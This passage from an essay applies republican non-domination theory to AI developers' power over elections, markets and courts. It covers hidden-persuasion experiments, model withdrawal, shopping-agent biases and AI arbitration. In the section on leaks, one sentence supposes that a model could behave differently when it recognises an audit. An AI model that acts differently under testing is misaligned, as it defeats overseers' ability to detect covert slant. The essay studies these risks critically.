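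They built an assistant resembling ChatGPT and paid people to use it for twelve weeks, with the first four to get used to it. In the last eight weeks, they secretly instructed the assistant to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation gave it a natural opening. Other participants used an ordinary assistant throughout, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

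Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. When these shifts are converted into votes on a ballot proposal for a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden persuasion moved the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the hidden persuasion runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so it may have changed no votes.

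The effect was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. Only about 3.4% of conversations in the hidden-persuasion group mentioned basic income, and 40% of the group never encountered it, although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who did receive the hidden arguments moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. A passing remark in a chat about something else seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

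This is the best evidence so far against the fear that a company could quietly turn an election, but a voter who asks an assistant about a candidate is in a different position from someone who asks about a budget and gets a sentence on basic income. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that is closer to the voter's situation. They paid people to discuss social media with an assistant, which was instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and the shift was 0.10 three weeks later. So a slanted answer may have more effect when the user raises the subject. The effect might still be smaller in an election, since most voters hold firmer views about candidates than about social media or basic income.

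The experiment also covers only one of the powers the last section described. Velez and colleagues changed the assistant's standing instructions but didn't retrain the model to be more persuasive, and they kept the instructions mild to avoid suspicion.

Even so, the slant was slightly noticeable. On a five-point scale, people in the hidden-persuasion group rated the assistant about 0.13 points higher for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 points higher for bias than people with an unaltered assistant did. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But differences this small show up only in averages across hundreds of people. Blatant slant is much easier for users to notice. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball.

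### How many voters ask

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow's 2026 report for AP-NORC, describes a poll of 2,140 US adults in late September 2026. Of those polled, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the same month, when elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. The two sets of figures are compatible, because someone who asks an assistant about an election once may have hundreds of other conversations with it.

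Wrong answers about how to vote can keep people from voting without changing their political views. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In NPR's own test, four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pushed. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

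Nobody appears to have chosen these errors, so they are not domination. But they would make deliberate errors harder to spot. If an assistant gave one party's supporters a registration deadline that was a week too late, each person who caught the mistake might take it for an ordinary error. The company would still run a considerable risk, because anyone can check a deadline against the official one, and an investigator who compared the answers given to different voters would find the pattern.

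### What it would take to change a result

Suppose 5 million people vote in an election and one candidate leads by 10,000 votes, or 0.2%. If 21% of voters consult AI, and half of those use the same assistant, it reaches 525,000 people. Suppose its owner slants the answers against the leader, and a net 1% of these people, or 5,250 voters, switch to the other candidate. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 10,500 and the other candidate wins by 500. If the owner only persuaded people to turn out, each would change the margin by one vote, and it would take more than 10,000 of them to change the result.

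More generally, let a be the share of voters who consult AI, m the share of them who use the slanted assistant, s the net share of its users who switch, and d the winner's lead as a share of all votes. The slant changes the result if 2 × a × m × s is greater than d. The table gives the value s must exceed when the assistant has half the users. The last column sets a to 10%, the share of adults in the AP-NORC poll who turn to AI to decide whom to vote for.

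| Winner's lead | Net switch needed if 21% consult AI | Net switch needed if 10% consult AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.95% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 5% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 10% |
| 2% | 9.5% | 20% |

A net switch of 1% is a plausible guess. It matches Velez and colleagues' estimate for hidden slant, but the true effect could easily be zero, and they studied a subject on which few people have firm opinions. Only the leader's supporters can switch away from the leader, so in an even race a net switch of 1% requires changing the votes of about 2% of those supporters who use the assistant. A lead of two points looks safe from any hidden slant that researchers have measured so far.

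The example also assumes that the election is close, which the owner can't know in advance. Suppose polls show a tie, and the final margin is normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. Moving the margin by 10,500 votes, or 0.21 points, would then change the winner only about 2% of the time. A net switch of 5% would change the winner about 10% of the time. The outsider in the committee example could see the votes before deciding which one to flip, and so could change the result far more often.

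An AI company with this much influence could improve a candidate's chances but could not choose the winner, so it would fall well short of being able to change results "more or less at will". It would still have more power than any voter, and the same slant could affect many elections at once. If a hundred races were as close as this one, a net switch of 1% would change the result in about two of them on average, which could decide who controls an evenly divided legislature.

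### Rivals, fading effects, leaks and newspapers

Competition from other assistants reduces the power itself. If the slanted assistant had a tenth of AI users instead of half, the change in the margin would fall from 10,500 votes to 2,100, however much its owner wanted to change the result. Voters who consult several assistants might also notice that one disagreed with the rest. Competition helps less if the assistants run on the same underlying model and so share its slant. Two owners who slanted their answers in opposite directions might cancel each other out, but voters would then be relying on the two being evenly matched.

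Persuasion also fades, so whatever an assistant tells people in June will have lost much of its effect by November. This reduces an owner's power over the result only if the owner has to act early, and the owner could wait until the last week. In the basic income experiment, the effect was about 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the final 24 hours, compared with 0.06 when Velez and colleagues counted openings in the final week. They caution that these groups weren't random, so the difference may have other causes. Early voting makes the timing harder, because the owner can no longer influence people who have already voted.

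The effect of a leak depends on when it happens. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, warned some Americans that a chatbot leaned towards the party they opposed. ChatGPT then tried to talk participants out of a mistaken belief about economics, and it was less persuasive when they thought it was biased. So if the public found out about a slant a month before polling day, the slant would probably have less effect. Exposure after polling day could only lead to the owner being punished. A recount can correct altered ballots, but nobody can reconstruct how people would have voted if their assistant had answered honestly.

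The prospect of a leak or of losing customers is mostly a deterrent, which makes misuse less likely but doesn't remove the ability to misuse the assistant. It should work well on a company that wants to stay in business, and less well on an employee acting alone or a government with no customers to lose. The reaction may also come too late. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people with the slanted assistant were less keen to keep using it afterwards, but they had sent about as many messages during the eight weeks as everyone else. Outside auditors who regularly put the same political questions to an assistant might catch a slant in time, unless the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

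Newspaper owners have always been able to slant coverage too, and few people conclude that readers are unfree, so why should anyone mind an AI company's power more than a press baron's? The comparison doesn't make the company's power any smaller, though, and republicans can object to both. An assistant has the advantage of answering in private, and most people who ask it a factual question probably don't expect it to take sides, whereas newspaper readers usually know which side their paper is on. But newspapers and broadcasters put politics in front of people every day, while an assistant mostly has to wait for a question. For now, a television network with a large audience may well have more power over an election than an AI company has through its assistant.

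## Markets: dependence on a supplier who can refuse, degrade or steer

An AI company can hurt a business that relies on its model just by closing the business's account. This is easier than changing an election, which requires influencing thousands of voters without knowing how close the race will be. The business may be able to buy a similar model from another company the same day, but republican theorists disagree about how much protection that option gives it.

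### Why a well-working market might dominate nobody

Anna, the trader with the friendly landlord, was unfree because he could turn her away at will. Suppose her town had twenty equally good squares, each with a different owner and empty pitches. Her landlord could still turn her away, but she would only have to move to another square.

Pettit, quoted in Taylor's *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013), remarks that nobody in a well-working labour market would be at a master's mercy, because anyone who suffered arbitrary interference could move to another job. Adam Smith had made a similar point about tradesmen, who depend a little on each of a thousand customers but not absolutely on any of them.

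The other protection is that nobody can set the terms. When there are many buyers and sellers, a shop that charges more than the going rate loses customers, and an employer who pays less loses workers. Taylor argues that such a market meets Pettit's conditions for the absence of domination. Nobody can interfere at will, because supply and demand fix the price, or with impunity, because anyone who tries loses trade.

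Gaus objected that competition looks like domination on Pettit's theory, since a rich firm could ruin a rival by cutting prices. Pettit had accepted that deliberate undercutting is a kind of interference. He answered that the rival can cut prices in turn, so neither is permanently exposed to the other unless their bargaining power is very unequal. This is a good answer for two bakers in the same street, but it is much weaker if one of them can afford to sell at a loss for years.

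Paul Sagar made a broader attack in *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (The Review of Politics, 2019). He argues that if the possibility of arbitrary interference makes people unfree, then markets put most people in the world in the position of slaves, and Pettit has no right to the "complacency" he professes about market exchange. Sagar concludes that we should doubt the theory of freedom rather than abolish markets. He also objects that Pettit treats a market as a series of deals between two parties. When a foreign company takes a local firm's customers, the courts, trade bodies and governments that make the competition possible are also involved.

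The first part of this argument proves less than Sagar wants. Pettit objects to powers that some agent already has, and in a crowded market a particular stranger usually has no such power over me. But Sagar is right that real markets often fall short of the twenty squares. Two years later, in *A Dialogue on Republicanism*, Pettit (2021) was less complacent. He wrote that a contract can lead to domination even if both parties entered it willingly, because leaving may become much harder for one than for the other. His example is a worker with no union, at a time of high unemployment, who doesn't complain about treatment they would normally object to. The employer can exercise this power without ever explicitly threatening to fire the worker.

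### Exit, and the need for some boss

Taylor's extreme case is a town with a single employer. Butte, Montana, came close to this when the Anaconda Copper Mining Company dominated its labour market. Such an employer can pay workers less than they add to its revenue and can favour some groups over others. If it pays more than it has to, the extra is a kind of charity. Workers with nowhere else to go are also exposed to much worse treatment, including physical abuse.

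Taylor's remedy is to make leaving easier. He thinks governments should break up cartels, tell workers about other jobs, help pay for them to move, and perhaps give everyone an unconditional income. He is wary of giving workers more say inside the firm instead. The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh argues that workers need that say because leaving is sometimes impractical. Taylor accepts that it may have been the best option in a place like Butte, but he fears that strong unions and intrusive regulators would become dominators themselves.

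He compares taking a job to ordering the chef's choice at a sushi restaurant. The chef decides what the diner eats, but the diner expects to enjoy it and could have eaten elsewhere, and they both understand that the chef will serve sushi. It would be odd to say that the chef dominates the diner.

Nineteenth-century labour republicans thought workers needed more than the freedom to change bosses. One of their journals, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complained that because a few people owned the land and tools, "the worker cannot produce without giving himself a boss, or master". The political theorist Alex Gourevitch calls this structural domination. Somebody looking for work is not yet under any particular employer's power, but cannot avoid coming under some employer's. Pettit and Lovett would answer that domination needs a dominator, and that an unfair distribution of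 property only makes it easier for individual employers to dominate people.

If every contract lets the boss dismiss people on a whim, changing jobs replaces one master with another. Taylor expects competition to produce workplaces with different amounts of managerial discretion, so that people who dislike being ordered about can accept lower pay for more independence. The unconditional income he proposes is meant to let people refuse every employer. If both worked, they would answer most of the labour republicans' complaint, but few workers have ever had such a choice of workplaces or such an income.

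A business that builds on AI may be in a similar position. It can leave any one developer, but if its competitors all use advanced models, it may have to use one too, and each developer may reserve the right in its contract to suspend customers at its discretion. Pettit lists corporations and their consumers among the relationships where such one-sided power can arise.

### When a developer withdraws a model

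Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, lost most of its direct access to Anthropic's Claude models in June 2025. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic gave it less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI, a main competitor of Anthropic, was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI, and added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Windsurf bought some access through other providers and promoted a Google model instead. The OpenAI deal collapsed in July, another company, Cognition, bought Windsurf, and Windsurf regained access to Claude.

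Anthropic had ordinary commercial reasons, and few people think a company must supply its rivals. It also isn't obvious that refusing to sell counts as interference. Pettit counts an offer as an extra option, and a company that has never offered a customer its product has taken nothing away. But as Taylor notes, Pettit has also written that context determines the baseline for judging whether someone has made a choice worse. If a business has built its product around a supplier's model and promised that product to its own customers, a supplier that cuts it off leaves it worse off than it could reasonably have expected.

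Windsurf could leave Anthropic, and in a sense had to, but its users could still get Claude from Windsurf's competitors. By Pettit's test, the relationship was lopsided, because Anthropic would lose one customer among many, while Windsurf might lose the main reason people chose it. Any complaint would belong to Windsurf's founders, staff and users, since a company has no basic liberties of its own. The episode also gives other start-ups that rely on Claude reason to consider how Anthropic would react before they agree to a merger, even if Anthropic never raises the subject.

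The case also exposes a gap in Taylor's argument. Losing trade is an effective punishment for a supplier that overcharges, because it wanted to keep the customer, but not for a supplier that wants the customer gone. To be protected against refusal, a customer needs a good alternative and enough time to switch to it. If moving to another model takes a month and the supplier gives five days' notice, the customer may go without proper service for more than three weeks.

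Having one alternative supplier doesn't protect customers if suppliers refuse the same people. Pettit recognised that employers who can jointly blacklist a worker have a master's power over that worker, even if each employer would be harmless alone. AI developers could do the same by sharing a list of banned customers. They could also do it without a list, if each expected the others to turn away anyone it had banned. A government order requiring all of them to refuse a customer would have the same effect.

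### Worse service for some customers

A supplier that wants to exploit a customer has no reason to refuse them, because it can keep the customer and deliver less, for example by sending some of their requests to a cheaper model. This is interference on Pettit's definition if the supplier sells the weaker service as the stronger one, because it misrepresents the option. Advertising the cheaper model under its own name and price would just be another offer.

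To pay each worker as little as possible, Taylor's single employer would need to know the lowest wage each would accept. It doesn't, so it has to guess from characteristics like age or sex. An AI supplier may be able to guess better what each customer would accept. It can see how heavily a customer uses the model, and perhaps whether the customer has started sending it less work, which would suggest they were trying a competitor. It could most safely neglect the customers who are unlikely to leave.

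Perfect competition assumes that buyers know what they are getting. Suppose a model used to answer 90% of a firm's questions correctly and now answers 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, by the usual statistical standard, the firm would have to mark about 700 answers from before the change and another 700 from after it. A software company that tests its product automatically could do this every night. Someone who asks a chatbot three questions a day would need more than a year to collect that many answers, even if they knew which ones were right. They may therefore never learn that the model has got worse, even though they are free to switch suppliers.

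Most bad answers have an innocent explanation. For example, a new version of a model can be worse at one task while being better at most others. Dissatisfied customers will therefore often suspect a supplier that has done nothing wrong. This uncertainty also gives the supplier more freedom to treat some customers badly, because it can easily deny their complaints.

### Agents that do the shopping

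People have begun to let AI agents choose and buy things for them. A buyer who lets an agent pick a kettle sees the one that arrives but not any better one the agent passed over, and so can't easily tell whether the agent chose well.

To measure what sways these agents, Amine Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) and had agents based on several leading models buy from it. They randomly varied each product's position on the page, price, ratings and labels. All the models favoured the top row but differed in which column they preferred. They avoided products marked as sponsored and favoured ones the shop endorsed. Small changes to a product's description, written to appeal to AI buyers, could also substantially increase a seller's share of sales.

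In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market where agents acting for 100 customers dealt with agents acting for 300 businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as making a better offer.

Nobody seems to have intended these biases, so they are not domination, and newer models may not share them. They show that someone could influence purchases without changing the model, by arranging the page or delaying some offers. A company that controls the agent can do this more directly, by training or instructing it to prefer certain sellers. Eight weeks of hidden argument barely moved the voters in Velez and colleagues' experiment, but an agent with permission to buy can act without changing its user's mind.

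Sellers are at risk as well as buyers. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 kettle purchases a month, split evenly between two equally good brands. If the agent's owner moves 1,000 purchases from one brand to the other, the first brand's sales through the agent fall by 20%. Buyers could switch to another agent, but they have no reason to, because they still get an equally good kettle. The manufacturer that lost sales has a serious complaint, but if it left the agent, it would lose its other 4,000 sales too.

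### What it costs to leave

Switching costs give a rough measure of a supplier's power. Suppose moving to another model would cost a firm S, mostly in staff time to rewrite its instructions and test everything again, and the next best model would be worth g less to it each month. If the firm plans T months ahead, leaving costs it S + gT. The firm would lose this much if its supplier refused to serve it, leaving aside any interruption. This is also the most the supplier could take, through higher prices or worse service, before the firm would do better to leave.

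If S is $60,000, g is $2,000 a month and T is twelve months, leaving costs $84,000, so the supplier could make the firm up to $7,000 a month worse off without losing it. A firm that can switch for $600 and loses nothing by using the next best model would put up with only $50 a month. The supplier may be equally free to mistreat both firms, but easy exit sets a low limit on the harm. This comes close to meeting the robustness test, because the limit stays the same however hostile the supplier becomes.

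The size of g depends partly on models with downloadable weights. A developer can't withdraw a copy that a customer already has, so these models come closest to letting businesses refuse every supplier, as Taylor's unconditional income would let workers refuse every employer. In late 2026 the best of them were still some months behind the best closed models.

For most work, a delay of a few months seems to matter little. If the gap were three months, a firm happy with its model in September could presumably do the same work with an open one in December, so g would be close to zero for that firm. But a lag can matter a great deal in a contest. A company defending its network with a model six months out of date may face attackers who have the newest. Benchmarks also average over many tasks, so an open model could match the best on one firm's work and be a year behind on another's.

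Most businesses don't own the machines to run a large model, so they rent them, often from the companies that already host the closed models. A customer who has been using Claude through Amazon may switch to an open model and still run it in an Amazon data centre. They no longer depend on Anthropic, but they still depend on Amazon, which also sells its own model. Counting developers therefore overstates the number of independent suppliers. Customers can also move between hosts, but this adds to S, particularly if their data and other software are already with one of them.

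### Whom exit protects

Exit works best for a business that uses AI for fairly routine work, keeps accounts with two suppliers on different hosts, and tests both regularly. Either supplier could refuse or cheat it for a few days, but could do little worse. The business is then close to Anna's position in the town with twenty squares. It has to pay for the testing and the second account, though, so a large firm can afford this independence more easily than a small one.

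Individuals who use an assistant for everyday questions can usually switch services easily, so a ban from one would be only an annoyance. They have much less protection against a slanted recommendation or a model that the supplier has weakened without telling them, because they are unlikely to notice either. Having someone competent check the existing services would help them more than having more services to choose from.

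Companies that sell a product built on the newest model are vulnerable to its developer, especially if they also compete with that developer. Network defenders have a similar problem, because the second-best model may not be good enough. Manufacturers and shops that reach their customers through other people's AI agents are even more vulnerable, because they can't choose which agent a customer uses and the customer's freedom to switch does little to help them.

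The ability to switch suppliers may not protect people at all when somebody else chooses the supplier. A hospital can change the model it uses, slowly and at some expense, but its patients can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions warehouse workers whose hours and jobs depend on an algorithm they can't challenge. Their employer's ability to buy a different algorithm doesn't free them, and if other warehouses use similar software, changing employers may not either. *What is economic liberty?* defines economic domination as having one's access to "civic capabilities" depend on other people's arbitrary economic power. By that standard, patients and workers like these are the downstream users who matter most, and a competitive market in AI models could leave their position unchanged.

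## Courts: power over the tools that judges and parties rely on

People who go to court are much like the hospital's patients, because the judge chooses the court's tools and the parties have to live with the result. They may also rely on tools of their own, as Ben does when an assistant drafts his complaint. Court judgments bind the parties, but they also restrain other holders of power. Courts protect traders like Ben, decide whether officials ran an election lawfully, and rule on what a government may do to an AI company. Someone with power over a court's tools may therefore be able to weaken people's protection in markets and elections too.

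The holder may be a party to the case. If a judge in Anthropic's dispute with the US government had used Claude for research, one side would have supplied the court's tool. A developer in that position would need to slant its tool's answers only in the few cases it cared about. If a tool handled 10,000 cases a year and gave the wrong answer in the five that involved its developer, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points, which a general test would almost certainly miss. The opposing lawyers would know whom to suspect only if they knew which tool the court used.

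### The case for letting rules apply themselves

Machines might free litigants from depending on a judge's will. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) starts from the old republican hope for a government of laws and not of men. But an official has to decide which law fits a case and what it requires, so people still depend partly on that official's will. In many places, for example, the police may search anyone they reasonably suspect of a crime. Citizens might adopt this standard democratically and be able to complain about its use, but it is so vague that the authorities will often defer to the officer. Anyone searched is then at the officer's mercy, even if the officer bears them no ill will.

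Pettit thinks such discretion is harmless if people can contest decisions and punish abuse, have good reason to trust the official, and share control of the law equally. The law must also rest on reasons that everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram doubt that these conditions are enough, and add that real officials seldom meet them. Pettit might answer that somebody has to apply the law, since otherwise citizens would be free to dominate one another. They reply that a machine with no will of its own could now apply it. The machine would apply the same rule to everyone, and nobody would have to flatter it or worry about its mood.

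Sparks and Jayaram consider the objection that the machine only carries out its designers' will. They answer that even this would be an improvement, because the designers would have to decide in general and in advance rather than case by case. They quote Lovett, who argues that people under a harsh but public rule at least know where they stand and can plan without currying favour with anyone.

They don't think this is enough to end domination, though. If a bank uses an algorithm to choose who gets a loan, and its customers can't influence or contest the decisions, the algorithm just passes on the bankers' will. A public system could avoid this by meeting conditions like Pettit's.

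### Where the discretion goes

The argument works well for red-light cameras, where the rule is simple and public and a driver can check the photograph. It works less well for a language model, because the benefit Lovett describes depends on the rule staying the same from case to case. Changing a statute usually takes a public vote, but a model's owner can replace the model overnight or give it an instruction that applies to a single case, and litigants may never find out. If an automated court will hear Ben's case on Friday and the developer, knowing this, updates the model on Thursday, the developer has at least as much discretion over Ben as a judge would have had.

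Sparks and Jayaram also borrow an argument from Kolodny, who sees an advantage in laws inherited from earlier generations, since nobody can be the social inferior of the dead. They think nobody can be the social inferior of a machine either. But unlike the dead, who can't amend their laws, a model's owners can still change it. The comparison would fit better if the court used a model that nobody could alter without a public decision.

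A company that can't alter the model may still be able to withdraw it. If the court has replaced its staff with the model, withdrawing it will delay the court's cases, which helps whichever side is content with things as they are. In Ben's case, delay would help his owner, because Ben would stay out of the market in the meantime.

Automation takes discretion away from officials but gives much of it to whoever trains, instructs or can withdraw the system. This may be an improvement if those people are under better public control than the officials were. But it also concentrates power, because whoever controls a model that every judge uses can affect all of their cases at once. A prejudiced judge affects only the cases that judge hears, and an appeal court may not share the prejudice.

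Sparks and Jayaram also have doubts about automation. We can blame judges and resent their decisions, and judges are likely to care, which gives the people they judge a little influence over them. We can't sensibly resent a machine, and if we blame its designers, they can say, sometimes truthfully, that they did not foresee what it would do in a particular case.

### Research and drafting

How much a holder of power over the model could change depends on what the court uses it for. The model might find cases and draft text, recommend a result to a judge, or decide the case itself.

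US federal judges who use AI use it mostly for research. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges in the courts they studied, and 112 replied. According to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026), over 60% had used an AI tool for work at least once, 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and over a third had never used any. The judges who did not reply may use AI more or less than those who did.

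If the figures hold for all 1,738 judges, about 390 of them use AI at least weekly. A company that supplied the tools for half of them would have a small part in the work of nearly 200 judges.

No single rule governs judges' use of AI. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that one in three of the judges in the study permit or encourage their staff to use AI, while 20% formally prohibit it and nearly 18% discourage it. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), guidelines written with contributions from appeal judges in Louisiana and Arizona, offers general advice that judges are free to ignore. So whether AI plays any part in someone's case may depend on which judge they get.

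A research tool could influence a ruling by leaving out a case that helps one side. The usual protection is that the judge and each side's lawyers search for the law separately. Suppose each of the three has a 20% chance of missing an important precedent. If they search independently, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If they all rely on a tool that leaves it out, they will all miss it unless somebody looks elsewhere. Using tools from different suppliers reduces the power itself, as competing assistants do in an election. Litigants without lawyers have less of this protection because they may have only the tool.

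In *Judging AI* (2025), a US judge describes using generative AI tools in a voting-rights trial with thousands of pages of evidence. A bad AI summary of such evidence could affect how a state runs its elections, even if no voter ever used the tool.

### Recommendations to a human arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to a trial, and its results usually bind the parties much as a court's judgment would. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs arbitrations, began offering an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes between two parties willing to argue in writing. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both sides submit their evidence and comment on the AI's summaries of it. The AI chooses a human arbitrator from the association's list and drafts a decision, called an award. The human can approve, edit or rewrite the draft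 before signing it.

The American Arbitration Association emphasises that a human makes every final decision. But its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* explains that the parties don't see the AI's draft. They can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote every line or signed the draft after a quick look.

The rules also leave the association with a good deal of power. It may "direct the AI as needed", and only it can interpret the rules. The parties agree that neither the association nor the arbitrator is liable for anything they do in the case, and that they won't ask either to testify about it. After signing the award, the arbitrator can correct clerical and arithmetic errors but can't reconsider the decision. The rules in force when a case begins apply until it ends, but they don't require the same version of the model to be used throughout.

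In the association's defence, nobody has to use the AI. If the other side declines, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The association will replace an arbitrator if a party has grounds to object, though the AI picks the replacement. Two building firms with good lawyers are probably as free to refuse as the diner at Taylor's sushi restaurant. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the system had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to it.

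Consent would mean less in consumer and employment cases, and Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the association expects to expand into them eventually. An employer could put agreement to the AI arbitrator into its standard contract, and a job applicant might have to accept it or look for other work.

Courts can intervene if an arbitrator relies too heavily on AI, and a Canadian court has set aside an award for this reason. But Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect that reliance if the award contained no glaring errors, such as invented cases.

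### What happens when the model changes

Experiments give some idea of how models would behave if they decided cases themselves. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied in whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The human judges were more lenient with the sympathetic defendant, and precedent had no clear effect on them. GPT-4o followed precedent whether or not the defendant seemed sympathetic, as law students had done.

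Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated the exercise with GPT-5 and a more ordinary case, which 61 federal judges had decided. A passenger in a car accident had suffered $750,000 worth of pain and other non-financial harm. She could recover all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, so $500,000 depended on which state's law applied. A Wyoming court had to use the law of the place where the accident happened, while a South Dakota court had to use that of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment took to be the state where both people had lived.

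Posner and Saran then tried other models. The table shows how often each one reached the result that the experiment treated as legally correct.

| Decision-maker | Rulings that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Human judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

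A litigant with the law on their side would have good reason to choose GPT-5 over a human judge, but the choice of model could decide the case. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where both people had lived, so its rulings were always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. If a Wyoming court had switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, another OpenAI model, the change would have reversed every one of its rulings, with $500,000 at stake in each. Nobody seems to have planned this difference between the models.

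The newest models were much more consistent. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed in every version of the case, and GPT-5 did not change its rulings when Posner and Saran told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o was less predictable. It upheld the conviction of a sympathetic defendant under each of the five legal philosophies they told it to adopt. But when they asked it to assess the lower court's decision as a legal scholar rather than rule as a judge, they report that it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic. The human judges had the opposite bias.

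Posner and Saran's experiments suggest that the best models would give steady rulings in a clear case if nobody interfered. They don't measure how far an owner could change those rulings on purpose, because Posner and Saran didn't retrain any models or try to make one favour one side. A developer could retrain a model to do that, and a deployer could simply instruct it to find for the defendant.

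South Dakota's law was also less clear than the experiment assumed. Posner and Saran think its standard gives judges some discretion, and they quote a judge who gave sensible reasons for applying Kansas law, including that the passenger received medical treatment there. GPT-5 never used this discretion. If South Dakota handed such cases to GPT-5, a tendency the model acquired in training would replace the judgement that the law leaves to judges. Citizens have some influence over who becomes a judge, and Posner and Saran doubt that voters would tolerate a machine over which they had no similar influence.

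### When a court official loses a service

Courts already depend on technology companies for more ordinary services. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, accusing the court of unfounded actions against the United States and Israel. In May, the Associated Press's *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (2025) cited court staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. Khan had to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

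Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft later told a committee of British MPs that the court itself had decided who kept access. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company then apologised for an inaccuracy in its account of its dealings with the court, but maintained that it had never stopped serving the court.

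It therefore remains disputed who disconnected the account. If Microsoft did, a company withdrew a court officer's service because a government had sanctioned him. If the court did, it may have been trying to protect its other services from the sanctions. Either way, Khan lost the account after a government that objected to the court's work sanctioned him, and the court could not overrule that government. Like the Dutch minister, the American government had an interest in the cases, but unlike the minister, it used its power.

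Khan could replace an email account fairly easily. A court that used one company's model to search its records and draft its judgments would need much longer to find and test a substitute. The court could avoid this risk by running a downloaded model on its own machines.

### Appeal, published reasons and human review

Courts already have ways to catch a judge's mistakes, and these should catch some of a model's too. If a court publishes its reasons, the losing side can check the cases it cites and look for gaps in the argument. This works best where the law is clear. In Wyoming, a ruling that ignored the place of the accident would contradict a rule that anyone can read. In South Dakota, a model could write a respectable opinion for either side, so someone could slant its rulings without introducing an obvious error.

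The reasons given for a decision may also fail to show what influenced it. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to consider sympathy, precedent no longer had a clear effect on its rulings, but the model still mentioned precedent in 89% of its explanations. Human judges' explanations can be just as misleading. None of the 31 judges in the original experiment mentioned sympathy, although it seems to have influenced them.

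Human review helps if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to disagree with the machine. Posner and Saran can imagine AI deciding low-stakes disputes under mechanical rules, subject to review by human judges. A reviewer could also spot wrong answers most easily in these cases. In a harder case, a judge who forms a view before reading the machine's draft is more likely to notice a slant than one who starts from the draft.

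An appeal can correct a wrong result only if somebody suspects that it is wrong. Posner and Saran cite a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some older models gave unstable answers to as many as half of a set of legal disputes, even at the setting meant to reduce randomness. If Ben ran his case through such a model again and got a different answer, he couldn't tell whether somebody had tampered with the first ruling or he had just been unlucky.

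Suppose a slanted model wrongly decides 100 cases, 20 of the losers appeal, and the appeal court corrects 80% of the rulings it hears. The court will correct 16 cases and leave 84 wrong. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that appeals could go to another automated system. If that system ran on the same model, it would probably share the slant, and even fewer losers would win their appeals. Ben would be safer if the appeal judges used a different company's model or none at all, because whoever slanted the first ruling could not slant the second in the same way.

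## Whether fair outcomes can make up for domination

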